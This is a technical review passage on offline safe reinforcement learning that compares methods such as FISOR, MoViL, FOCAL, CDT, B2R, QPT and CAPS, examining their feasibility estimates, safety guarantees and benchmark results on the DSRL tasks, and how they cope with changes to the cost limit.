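Training on this rule directly can fail, because wrong answers satisfy it too. If V_h were 100 in every state, both sides would equal 100, and every state would count as unsafe. *V-OCBF* describes this problem for a similar rule. FISOR uses a discounted version that Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

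Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }.

With γ = 0.99, a constant value of 100 no longer satisfies the rule, because the right-hand side gives the true h(s) a weight of 1% and falls below 100. The discounted rule has exactly one solution, which approaches the original V_h as γ approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

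The minimum over actions causes the usual offline problem, because it would pick out unlogged actions whose hazard the network underestimates. FISOR therefore never evaluates unlogged actions during this stage. It fits V_h(s) to the Q_h values of the logged actions by minimizing the average of

|τ − 1(u > 0)| · u², where u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

With τ = 0.5, this would give the average hazard of what the drivers did. FISOR uses τ = 0.9, so an action safer than V_h affects the estimate nine times as much as one equally far above it. This is called reversed expectile regression. *Implicit Q-learning*, an earlier offline method, uses the unreversed form to estimate the highest reward among logged actions, and FISOR uses that form for its reward critics. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which applies the reversed form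 to a driving system, explains that V_h approaches the lowest hazard among the logged actions as τ approaches 1.

### One policy with two objectives

FISOR trains its policy to imitate logged actions, with a weight w(s, a) on each:

- if V_h(s) ≤ 0: w = exp(3 A_r) when Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and w = 0 otherwise
- if V_h(s) > 0: w = exp(−5 A_h).

A_r is the estimated reward of the action minus the estimated reward value of the state, and A_h is the corresponding difference in hazard. In a feasible state, the policy copies actions with high A_r and ignores any that would lead out of the feasible region. In an infeasible state, the policy ignores reward and copies the actions with the lowest hazard, whereas CPQ has no preference for less hazardous actions there.

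The policy is a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct good actions in one state without averaging them into a bad one. During deployment, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest value from its safety critic, Q_h. CPQ does not use its safety critic during deployment.

Training happens in separate stages. The hazard and reward critics don't depend on the policy, so errors in the policy cannot affect them, as they can in methods with a cost multiplier. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, argue that methods which learn safety and reward separately and then switch between them often give up reward. They instead learn a single function of the state and a target return z, which is non-negative exactly when some policy can earn at least z and stay safe throughout. The policy then aims for the largest z for which the function is non-negative.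 They report near-zero violations in boat navigation and robot tasks, but EpiFlow also learns only from logged actions and has no information about states missing from the data.

### What a crude safety label does to the region

A distance such as 10 minus the gap gives a graded h, but DSRL records only a cost for each step. Zheng and colleagues therefore set h to −1 when the cost is zero and to 25 when it is positive. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted V_h was near 0, which they could check without running the policy. The formulas above imply that this choice has consequences even if the critics fit perfectly.

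If a violation is unavoidable but k steps away, the discounted value of the state is −1 + 26 × 0.99ᵏ. This is positive up to k = 324 and negative from k = 325, so a state 325 or more steps from an unavoidable violation counts as feasible. This hardly matters for collisions, which usually become unavoidable only shortly before they happen. It could matter for slow hazards, such as a van without enough charge to get back to the depot.

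The label can also make the feasible region too small. Suppose some of the logged actions in a state are harmless, with Q_h = −1, and the rest cause a violation at the next step, with Q_h ≈ 24.7. With τ = 0.9, V_h is at or below zero only if at least 73% of the logged actions are harmless. With an unsafe label of 1 instead of 25, 10% would be enough. A state therefore counts as infeasible if only half the drivers took the safe way out. This error is fairly benign because the policy then minimizes the hazard and still selects the safe action, though it gives up reward.

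Random events are more of a problem for FISOR. Suppose holding speed behind a lorry is harmless unless a second lorry pulls out behind the car, which happens with probability q and causes a violation at the next step. The critic learns the average outcome, Q_h = −1 + 25.7q, so the action counts as satisfying the hard constraint whenever q is below about 3.9%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints can be difficult for FISOR.

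Finally, V_h measures the worst violation and ignores how many there are. With a yes-or-no label, all violations are equally bad. Once the car is too close to the lorry, h is 25 and every action has Q_h = 25, whether it ends the violation or prolongs it, so all weights are equal and the policy imitates the log. Before a violation, the discount gives later violations lower scores than earlier ones. One violating step straight away scores 24.7, while fifty violating steps that begin 21 steps from now score about 20, so FISOR would choose the fifty. The first option is far safer by the benchmark's measure, which is the total number of violating steps.

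### Results at stricter limits

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks. They set the cost limit at 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two suites, half the lowest limit the original benchmark used for each. Each score is an average over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. The table counts the tasks with a normalized cost above 1. As in the previous section, the last column leaves out policies that earned almost no reward.

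| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Over the limit (of 26) | Within the limit, reward above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC (imitates the whole log) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 26 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 9 | 8 | 9 | 26 | 0 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 7 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| TREBI (plans with a diffusion model) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 3 |
| CDT | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 7 |
| CPQ | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
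| FISOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

CPQ met the limit on 13 tasks, but its highest normalized reward on those tasks was 0.08. On CarButton1 its normalized cost was 40.06, or about 400 per episode, while the highest cost of any episode in that task's log was 250. FISOR also earned almost no reward on four tasks: the two Button tasks, CarGoal2 and the swimmer. On the other 22, it kept cost below the limit and earned a useful reward. No other method in the table did both on more than seven tasks.

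All 26 FISOR results use the same settings, so FISOR avoids much of the task-by-task tuning that inflates other methods' scores. Zheng and colleagues did test several values of τ and of the number of candidates on CarPush1 by running the policies. Changing either one mainly affected how cautious the policy was and had little effect on whether it met the limit.

In three environments, Zheng and colleagues retrained the soft-constraint methods with three different cost limits. Most methods were highly sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a lower limit produced a higher final cost. Kim and colleagues later saw the same reversal in some of the methods they compared with CORSDICE. A user who tightens the limit as a precaution can therefore end up with a more dangerous policy. FISOR never uses the limit, so it avoids this problem but also cannot adjust to a different limit. If the limits in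 the 26-task comparison were halved again, FISOR's policies and costs would not change, and its costs would exceed the limit in five tasks.

On six navigation tasks, Zheng and colleagues trained one version of FISOR that gave no weight to infeasible states and another that replaced the diffusion model with a simple Gaussian policy.

| Task | Full FISOR | No objective outside the region | No diffusion model |
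|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |

Each change put five of the six tasks over the limit. The first result shows that these policies often enter states that FISOR considers infeasible, because otherwise removing the objective would have made little difference. But with a weight of zero, the policy learns nothing in those states, so the test shows that some training there is essential, but not that minimizing hazard works better than, say, plain imitation. The second result means that reachability alone doesn't explain FISOR's safety.

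A third test, on the eight Bullet tasks, used a total-cost critic instead of V_h to decide which states were feasible. Reward fell on every task, and two tasks went over the cost limit, with a normalized cost of 5.12 on DroneRun. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lost reward to the problem with exact zeros described above, which made the estimated infeasible region far too large.

They also trained FISOR and the stronger competitors on half and on one tenth of the trajectories. With one tenth, every competitor failed badly, while FISOR still met the limits, though its costs rose slightly. In a later test by Keswani and colleagues, FISOR's normalized cost on AntRun rose from 0.03 with the full log to 0.22 with half and 0.67 with a quarter. Both tests reduced the number of trajectories but kept the range of logged behaviour roughly the same, so they are better evidence about small samples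 than about logs with whole situations missing.

### Does FISOR guarantee safety?

The abstract of the FISOR paper describes FISOR as the only method that can "guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks". In the experiments, this means that its average normalized cost was below 1 on every task. That satisfies the soft constraint, which FISOR was meant to improve on, but the hard constraint requires a cost of zero. The average was 0.00 on seven tasks and positive on the other 19. On CarPush2 it was 0.89, or about 8.9 per episode at a cost limit of 10. Zheng and colleagues say in an appendix that FISOR has difficulty reaching zero violations in some cases.

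The averages also cover several training runs. Keswani and colleagues report the same FISOR scores with standard deviations over three runs. For CarGoal1, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.57. At least one of the three runs must therefore have scored 1.16 or higher, which means its policy broke even the soft limit.

The theory has a gap as well, which Zheng and colleagues identify themselves. The argument that the car never has to leave the region needs the policy to choose an action with Q_h ≤ 0 in every state it reaches. Training can enforce this only in logged states. The step from one to the other requires

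d^π(s) / d^D(s) ≤ C

for some constant C, where d^π(s) is the share of its steps that the policy spends in state s and d^D(s) is that state's share of the log. This is the coverage condition from the first section, applied to states. If drift takes the car into a state that the log lacks, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee lapses.

The run-time check can still fail in states the data doesn't cover. If the car were squeezed between two lorries, it would still generate 16 candidate actions and rank them by Q_h, but the network was not trained on data from that position and may rank them wrongly. The objective for infeasible states helps when the log includes drivers who got out of trouble, because the policy can copy them. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which uses the same kind of region for online learning, states that its learned restriction to feasible actions does not by itself guarantee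 safety. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that estimating these value functions well takes many samples.

The feasible region changes when deployment conditions change. At 25 metres per second, a car needs about 45 metres to stop on a dry road and more than 200 on ice. If traffic has stopped 100 metres ahead, the state is feasible on the dry roads in the log but infeasible on icy ones. FISOR would still maximize reward there, because it learned the region's boundary from dry roads. The DSRL results don't cover this kind of shift.

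### Monotone viability learning: sets in place of values

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Ziqian Wang and Zhen Zhang released in November 2026, criticizes discounted hazard values. In some versions, the values shrink towards zero as the danger gets further away, so a small network error can flip the sign. In FISOR's version, the zero threshold no longer marks the exact edge of the feasible region, as the 325-step example illustrates. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) similarly objects that some discounted formulations become solvable only by changing what the value means.

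Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, learns a series of sets. K₀ contains every state that is safe now. K₁ contains the states in K₀ from which some action leads back into K₀, K₂ contains the states in K₁ from which some action leads back into K₁, and so on. K₅₀ therefore contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for the next 50 steps. The sets can only shrink, and Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, the sets converge to the true feasible region.

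To estimate the sets from a log, MoViL labels a transition 1 if it caused no violation and its next state was in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network predicts the share of 1s among transitions from each state, and the state stays in the set if the predicted share is at least 10%. The labels are always 0 or 1, however far ahead the danger lies. If the log shows a state followed by 50 safe steps, MoViL keeps it in K₅₀ even if the network would remove it.

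The policy is trained by simple imitation of logged trajectories with high reward and a cost of at most 10. Before each step, a second network estimates the probability that the proposed action leads safely back into the set. If that probability is below 0.99, MoViL compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Wang and Zhang compared the learned regions with a numerical solution for a simulated car that must avoid a circular obstacle by steering at constant speed.

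| Method | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% |
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% |

They criticize FISOR for its caution, and MoViL's region is clearly more accurate overall. But FISOR's only errors were rejecting states that could have been kept safe, while MoViL accepted a few states from which a crash was unavoidable. If they kept FISOR's labels of −1 and 25, the 73% requirement would help explain its caution, since only a minority of steering actions avoid the obstacle from close range. Their 200,000 transitions came from starting points spread over the whole area, with extra ones near the obstacle, so this test does not show how either method performs where data is sparse.

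On 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks with a cost limit of 10, MoViL never exceeded the limit, and its highest normalized cost was 0.11, or about 1 per episode. In Wang and Zhang's table, FISOR exceeded the limit on one task, driving on easy roads in dense traffic, with a normalized cost of 1.26. CPQ exceeded it on four tasks.

FISOR's score on that task is surprisingly high. A score of 1.26 at a limit of 10 means a cost of 12.6 per episode, whereas the 0.25 that Zheng and colleagues reported at a limit of 5 means about 1.3. FISOR doesn't use the limit in training, so the two costs should be similar. On AntRun, the cost is 7.6 in the newer table and about 0.15 in the older one. If the newer scores are right, FISOR exceeds a limit of 5 on four of the 17 tasks, compared with none in the original paper.

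Some of those scores may come from earlier papers that used other limits, though. Four of the CPQ entries, including 13.67 on BallRun, match Zheng and colleagues' table to the second decimal, and that table used a limit of 5. Even if FISOR's 1.26 was measured at a limit of 5, its cost would be 6.3, about five times the original figure.

On the Bullet tasks, MoViL's imitation policy had an average cost close to the limit even without a run-time check, so part of MoViL's safety came from filtering the training data. Adding the check reduced the cost much further. Wang and Zhang's theorem about learning the sets from a log assumes that transitions are deterministic and that, in every state to be recovered, the logged drivers chose a safe continuation with at least some minimum probability. The second assumption is again a coverage condition, and nobody can verify it for states that the log doesn't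 contain.

### Latent feasibility guidance: the same region, a different policy

Keswani and colleagues' FOCAL, also from November 2026, keeps FISOR's region, including the labels of −1 and 25, but changes how the policy uses it. They object to FISOR's exponential weights. In an infeasible state, FISOR weights an action by exp(−5 A_h), so underestimating its hazard by 0.5 multiplies the weight by about 12. A few such errors can dominate training. They prove that with these weights, the variance of the policy update grows exponentially with the variance of the critic's error, while the variance of FOCAL's update has a bound that grows only linearly.

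The proof applies to weights with no upper limit, but FISOR caps them at 100 inside the region and 150 outside. Outside the region, a weight reaches the cap once the action's hazard is about 1 below the state's value, on a scale from −1 to 25. An action that lowers the hazard by 10 therefore gets the same weight as one that lowers it by 2.

FOCAL shifts each logged action toward higher predicted reward in a feasible state and toward lower predicted hazard in an infeasible one. A penalty on the distance from the logged action keeps the shift small. The policy is a CVAE, the type of model that CPQ uses to detect unfamiliar actions, but here its decoder produces actions. The method draws the decoder's latent codes from a wide range when V_h is near −1 and from a narrow range when V_h is near or above zero, because a narrow range yields more typical actions. It then discards candidates with Q_h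 > 0 and takes the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest. If it discards them all, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted hazard.

In tests on two tasks, a version with capped exponential weights went over the limit at several points during training, while the standard version stayed below it. On CarGoal1, the variable range gave a normalized cost of 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed ranges. FOCAL is also faster than FISOR, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking robot, compared with about 18.

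Keswani and colleagues used the same limits and tasks as Zheng and colleagues, except that they replaced the two CarPush tasks, one of which had FISOR's highest cost, with two speed tasks. FOCAL and FISOR met the limit on all 26 tasks. LSPC, which had stayed under the limit on all 28 tasks in its own paper, exceeded it on 11.

| Task group | FOCAL reward | FOCAL normalized cost | FISOR reward | FISOR normalized cost |
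|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FOCAL got more reward than FISOR in the two robot suites, but in the driving tasks it had almost three times FISOR's cost for the same reward. FOCAL's average cost can also be below the limit when individual policies exceed it. On CarGoal2, its mean cost was 0.65 times the limit and the standard deviation was 1.10, which is possible only if one of the three policies had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two had almost none. The published standard deviations imply that at least one FOCAL policy exceeded the limit on at least four of the 26 tasks, compared with at least two tasks for FISOR.

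The most direct evidence about the learned region comes from Keswani and colleagues, who checked the hazard critic's predictions. Among steps followed by a violation later in the episode, the critic had rated the chosen action as feasible 12.5% of the time on CarCircle, 22.1% on AntCircle and 25.7% on DroneRun. Some of these ratings may have been correct, because the action may have left a safe way out that the policy then missed. Across five tasks, the critic also rated between 9% and 32% of safe steps as infeasible. FISOR trains its critic with the same labels and update rule, so it likely makes similar errors.

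Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL "does not provide a state-wise safety guarantee at deployment" and add that the critic's accuracy depends on how well the log covers the boundary between safe and unsafe states. To test this, they trained FOCAL on only the lowest-cost 20% of trajectories in three speed tasks. Its cost was zero on all three, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on the hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on the ant. Even these trajectories had average costs between 10 and 19, so the critic still had violations to learn from.

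## Policies that accept a new cost limit at run time

FISOR's policies behave the same way whatever the cost limit, while CPQ and COptiDICE need retraining for each new limit. Several newer methods train once and let the user change the limit at run time without retraining (a zero-shot change). In the largest test of such changes, which covered 38 tasks, one of these methods stayed within the loosest limits on 33 tasks and within the tightest on 18.

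### Why a new limit is a form of shift

Suppose the delivery company lowers its limit from 10 to 5 and keeps the same trained policy, which receives the 5 as a new input. The roads are the same, but the policy now has to act in combinations of state and remaining budget that the log may not contain. For example, the log may include plenty of motorway driving and many trips with a cost of 5, but if all the low-cost trips used quiet side streets, the log has no example of motorway driving with a remaining budget of 5. The log therefore has to cover combinations of state, action and remaining budget.

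### The Constrained Decision Transformer

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these methods, CDT. CDT uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next action from the last ten steps. For each step, the network receives the state, the action, a reward target R and a cost target C.

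Training is mostly imitation. The targets are the reward and cost that the logged driver went on to collect, so a trip with a total cost of 10 starts with C = 10. At run time, the user chooses the starting targets and the program updates them after each step:

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − rₜ,  Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ − cₜ.

C therefore works as a remaining budget. But the network has only learned what drivers did when the rest of the trip incurred a cost of C, and it does not block actions that would exceed the budget. The method also needs to measure cost immediately. If a faulty distance sensor reports no violations, the budget stays at 10 however closely the car follows other vehicles.

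The two targets can conflict. Suppose the user asks for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, but no logged trip with a cost of 10 or less earned more than 72. The network could aim for the reward and overspend, or keep to the budget and earn less. CDT teaches it the second response by adding relabelled trips to the log:

1. Pick a cost target κ at random between the lowest and highest total costs in the log.
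2. Pick a reward target ρ that is higher than any logged trip with that cost achieved.
3. Find the logged trip with the highest reward among those with a cost of at most κ.
4. Copy that trip, raising all its reward targets by ρ minus its true reward and all its cost targets by κ minus its true cost.

If the best trip earned a reward of 72 at a cost of 8, its copy starts with a reward target of 90 and a cost target of 10, and ends with 18 and 2 left over. The network learns to imitate the best safe trip when it is given targets that are impossible to meet.

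This makes the method sensitive to luck, because the trip with the highest reward may have earned it because the road was empty. Liu and colleagues tested this on a drone task by falsely labelling up to 2% of trajectories as having high reward and low cost. They tried two defences: spreading the relabelling over several similar trajectories, and deleting isolated outliers. CDT met the cost limit in nine of the ten tests, exceeding it only when 2% of trajectories were falsely labelled and the second defence was used.

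### A budget of 10 running down

The hypothetical trip below lasts 300 steps, and each step spent too close to another vehicle costs 1.

| Point in the trip | Cost so far | Remaining budget | Logged trips with this budget at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | Many |
| Step 100 | 4 | 6 | Many |
| Step 200 | 9 | 1 | Some |
| Step 240 | 10 | 0 | Some |
| Step 241 | 11 | −1 | None |

The negative cost target in the last row can't occur in the log, because a logged target is a sum of future costs, which is never negative, and relabelling only raises it. So once the car has exceeded its cost limit, when caution matters most, the network receives an input that was absent from its training data.

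A tight limit can cause problems from the first step. Suppose the lowest-cost trip in the log had a cost of 6 and the user sets a limit of 3. The log shows a remaining budget of 3 only partway through trips, after the driver has incurred some cost, so the network has no example of leaving the depot with that budget. It might drive more carefully than any logged driver, or it might drive as it would with a budget of 6, which gives a normalized cost of 2. Relabelling doesn't help, because it never sets a target below the lowest logged cost and has no trip with a cost of 3 or less to copy.

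### CDT's own tests

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five Bullet tasks, using logs from an online learner whose cost limit rose from 5 or 10 to 80 during training. At a limit of 10, CDT met the limit on all five tasks, with costs between 0.45 and 0.88 times the limit. Without relabelling, it exceeded the limit on all five, with costs between 1.35 and 1.89 times the limit.

CDT also samples its actions from a learned distribution. A version that always took a single predicted action had a cost of 17.53 on the running car, compared with 0.45 for CDT. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an action unlike those in the training data is wrongly predicted to be safe, a deterministic policy always takes it, while a random one sometimes takes an action closer to the data.

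One test of limit changes kept the reward target fixed and varied the cost target without retraining. Within the logged range, the measured cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. The measured cost levelled off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the log. A simpler imitation policy that took the limit as an extra input did worse at these higher targets. Its cost rose sharply on the car-running task, and its reward dropped on other tasks.

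A limit above the range of logged costs is easier to meet than one below it. If the costliest logged trip has a cost of 70 and the limit is 100, a policy that repeats that trip is still safe. If the limit is below the range, a policy whose cost levels off at the lowest logged cost would break it. Liu and colleagues describe the result above the range as successful extrapolation. Their stated aim covers only limits between the lowest and highest logged costs, and they don't discuss a test below that range.

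In the wider DSRL comparison, where one trained model faced all three limits, CDT exceeded the limit on 17 of the 38 tasks.

### Boundary-to-Region supervision

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute some of these failures to how CDT handles its reward and cost targets. The policy should aim for the reward target, but the cost limit is only a maximum, so a trajectory with a cost of 2 satisfies a limit of 10 as well as one with a cost of 9. CDT learns how to act under a limit of 10 mostly from trajectories with a cost of about 10, which may be rare and leave no margin for error.

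B2R first deletes every logged trajectory whose cost is over the limit. It then raises the cost targets of the remaining trajectories so that they all start at the limit. With a limit of 10, trajectories that cost 2, 6 and 9 all start with a target of 10 and finish with 8, 4 and 1 remaining. CDT relabels only the best safe trajectories in this way, whereas B2R relabels all the safe ones and trains only on them.

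B2R's average cost was within the limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, and the other three were circling tasks with normalized costs of 1.36, 1.90 and 2.14. These results aren't zero-shot, because B2R needs the limit to filter and relabel the log, and Su and colleagues trained a separate model for each limit. Some of B2R's advantage over CDT may come from having to handle only one limit at a time. The relabelling also seems to help, since B2R's costs rose on most of nine tasks when Su and colleagues left it out.

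An obvious fix for CDT was also tested: setting its target cost below the real limit. The table shows normalized cost relative to the real limit.

| Task | Target at 70% of the limit | 80% | 90% | 100% | B2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant speed task | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Car circling | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Driving, hard roads, dense traffic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
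| Driving, medium roads, medium traffic | 1.85 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.63 |

On three tasks, lowering the target reduced the cost or left it unchanged. On the fourth, the target made almost no difference, so lowering it as a precaution would have done little. CDT's results on that task also vary a lot. Su and colleagues' main table, which takes some scores from the DSRL benchmark, gives CDT a cost of 0.75 there.

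One version of B2R accepts different limits at run time. Su and colleagues relabelled the log separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merged the three sets and trained a single model on three tasks. It met the limit in eight of nine cases and had a normalised cost of 1.12 in the ninth, where a model trained for that limit alone scored 1.08. They tested it only at the three limits used in training, so the result is not evidence that it can handle a limit between them, such as 15, and even less that it can handle one below them, such as 5.

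Tighter limits also leave B2R with less data. At a limit of 10, Su and colleagues kept only 5% of the safe trajectories, and the costs on two circling tasks rose to 2.50 and 2.37. When they kept 20%, both tasks were back within the limit, but a driving task had a cost of 2.57. If no logged trajectory meets the limit, B2R obviously fails because it has nothing to train on. CDT, however, accepts a limit of 3 without warning that the log contains no similar trajectories.

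Su and colleagues also offer a safety theorem, but its published proof does not show that the cost stays within the limit. The proof assumes that the predicted cost is at most κ − δ/2, where κ is the limit and δ is a safety margin, and allows a total prediction error of up to δ. The actual cost can therefore reach κ + δ/2, which is 12 for a limit of 10 and a margin of 4.

### Adding cost critics to the sequence model

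CDT and B2R learn about cost only through the targets. The Q-learning penalized transformer (QPT), which Hu and colleagues released in September 2026, adds critics that predict reward and cost. The network is trained to imitate the log, as in CDT, but with a bonus for actions with high predicted reward and a penalty for actions with high predicted cost. This is meant to combine safe parts of different trips, including trips that were unsafe overall.

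At run time, QPT generates 50 candidate actions by varying the reward target while keeping the cost target fixed. It discards those whose predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget and picks whichever of the rest has the highest predicted reward.

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on two tasks. On the hopper speed task, relabelling alone cut the normalized cost from 1.49 to 0.65. Adding only the reward critic during training raised it to 0.99, while adding only the cost critic cut it to 0.22, with much less reward. The full method had a cost of 0.45 and earned the most reward.

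With a limit of 10, QPT met the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, CDT on 23, and CAPS, described below, on 25. Thirteen of QPT's costs were 0.90 or higher, partly because Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those within the limit. They needed the simulator to find that configuration, as Kim and colleagues did with CORSDICE.

Hu and colleagues compared QPT and CDT zero-shot by varying the cost limit on several tasks and adjusting the reward target each time. On three tasks, both methods stayed within the limit and QPT did better. On two button-pressing tasks, CDT earned more reward but exceeded the limit, while QPT stayed within it. They present the results as curves, with no count across the benchmark, and don't discuss limits outside the range of the logged costs.

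QPT's cost critics have two weaknesses that could matter here. First, QPT trains two cost critics and uses the lower estimate in the training target, which creates a bias towards underestimating cost. CPQ avoids this bias by training only one. Second, the critics take the state and action as inputs but not the cost limit. How the policy drives later depends on that limit, so the same action may be followed by a cost of 4 under a tight limit and 30 under a loose one, yet each critic gives the same estimate for both.

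### CAPS: switching between fixed policies

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, which avoids this second problem by training its networks without the cost limit. CAPS trains one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost. It can also train policies in between, but the main experiments use only these two. The cost critic predicts the future cost of taking an action and then following the cost-minimizing policy, which doesn't depend on the limit.

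At each step, both policies propose an action. CAPS keeps a proposal if

cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ,

and takes the one with the higher predicted reward. If neither passes, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost.

Suppose the car has incurred a cost of 6 and its limit is 10. The reward policy proposes overtaking, with a predicted future cost of 5, and the cost policy proposes staying behind the lorry, with a predicted future cost of 2. Overtaking would bring the total to 11, so the car stays behind, but with a limit of 12 it would overtake. An unusual limit changes the result of this comparison without giving any network an unfamiliar input. If the limit is impossibly low, CAPS follows the proposal with the lower predicted cost at every step.

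Chemingui and colleagues tested the same trained policies at six pairs of limits. They ran CAPS with two offline learning methods, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and SAC+BC, which combines an actor-critic method with imitation. The table shows the number of the 38 DSRL tasks on which the policies stayed within the limit.

| Limit in Safety-Gymnasium | Limit in the other two suites | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
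|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS beat CDT at every setting, but both versions of CAPS violated the tightest limits on more than half of the tasks. CDT met fewer limits here than in Hu and colleagues' comparison, where it succeeded on 23 tasks at a limit of 10, probably because they picked CDT's best configuration for each task too.

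One cause of the violations at tight limits may be that the cost-minimizing policy isn't very safe. It shares most of a neural network with the other policy, which improves the overall results but makes the cost-minimizing policy incur more cost. On CarGoal1, a navigation task, the cost-minimizing policy trained with IQL had a cost of about 10 without sharing and about 15 with it. At a limit of 10, CAPS would then fall back on a policy that itself exceeds the limit. This is consistent with the normalized cost of 1.25 that Hu and colleagues report for CAPS on that task.

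Another experiment supports the claim from the first section that cost estimates have to be more accurate than reward estimates. Chemingui and colleagues trained new critics to evaluate each of the two policies separately. Replacing only the reward critic made little difference. When they also replaced the cost critic, the new cost estimates exceeded the limit so often that CAPS kept choosing the most cautious action and earned little reward.

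CAPS also has a safety bound. If the cost critic is perfect, the expected cost from the start of an episode is at most

max{ V_c, κ } + Tε,

where V_c is the lowest achievable cost and T is the number of steps. ε measures the effect of chance: it is the largest gap in lowest achievable future cost between two states that could follow the same action. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and the policy meets any achievable limit. Otherwise the bound loosens quickly. With 300 steps and ε = 0.05, a limit of 10 guarantees only a cost of 25 or less. If a second lorry might pull out and raise the lowest achievable cost from 6 to 30, ε is at least 24 and the bound is useless. A perfect critic is also a lot to assume in offline learning.

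Another approach, constraint-conditioned learning, gives the policy the cost limit as an input and estimates values for limits it didn't train on. Chemingui and colleagues describe a 2023 method of this kind for online learning, where the policy can try different limits and correct its mistakes. An offline version, constraint-conditioned actor-critic, followed in 2025 and has to estimate the values for new limits from logged data alone.

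### Limits inside and outside the logged range

The tightest limits in these tests were probably within the logged range. BC-Safe imitates only episodes that meet the limit, and Hu and colleagues could train it for a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks. Chemingui and colleagues later did the same for a limit of 5 on the eight Bullet tasks. The logs therefore contained episodes that met these limits, though probably not many, and many violations still occurred.

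A zero-shot change to a limit inside the range can still be unsafe. The evidence is fairly good for moderate and loose limits, where CAPS succeeded on about 30 or more of the 38 tasks. QPT has the best results at tight limits, but Hu and colleagues used the simulator to select its configurations, and they tested changing the limit on far fewer tasks.

A theorem in Hu and colleagues' paper helps explain why rare costs are difficult. For a sequence model such as CDT, it bounds the cost in excess of an optimal policy's by

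ε(1/α + 3)H².

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that a step has an unexpected outcome, and α is the smallest probability, over all starting states, that the behaviour policy's total cost equals the requested one. With H = 300 and ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 12 if α is 10% and about 93 if α is 1%. If drivers starting from a crowded depot never had a cost of 5, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, even if drivers starting from other depots often had that cost. QPT's own bound subtracts a term for the improvement its critics provide, but the proof assumes that improvement.

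When the requested limit is above the range of costs in the logged data, CDT's curves suggest that the policy's cost levels off and stays within the limit. None of these papers describes a test with a limit below that range. Such a test could use the DSRL filters to remove the lowest-cost episodes before training, then request a limit below the costs of those that remain. CAPS has the most sensible design for this case because it falls back on its safest policy, but that policy's cost may still exceed the limit.

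Before it changes anything, a company can at least check its log for trips within the new limit. Finding none would be a clear warning, but any trips it does find may all have taken place on quiet roads, so they would offer only limited reassurance.

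## Logs that contain no violations

The methods in earlier sections learn what is dangerous from recorded violations. Many industrial logs contain few or none, because operators took care to avoid them. For example, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes data centre operators who manage cooling conservatively because an outage can cost over $1 million. Fixed rules and safety limits keep the equipment in a narrow range of conditions, so the logs cover little else.

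Training on logs that contain only safe behaviour often produces an unsafe policy. FISOR met the cost limit on all 26 tasks in its original tests. When another team removed the violations from the logs of 17 tasks, FISOR exceeded the limit on all 17.

### A corridor with an unlogged ledge

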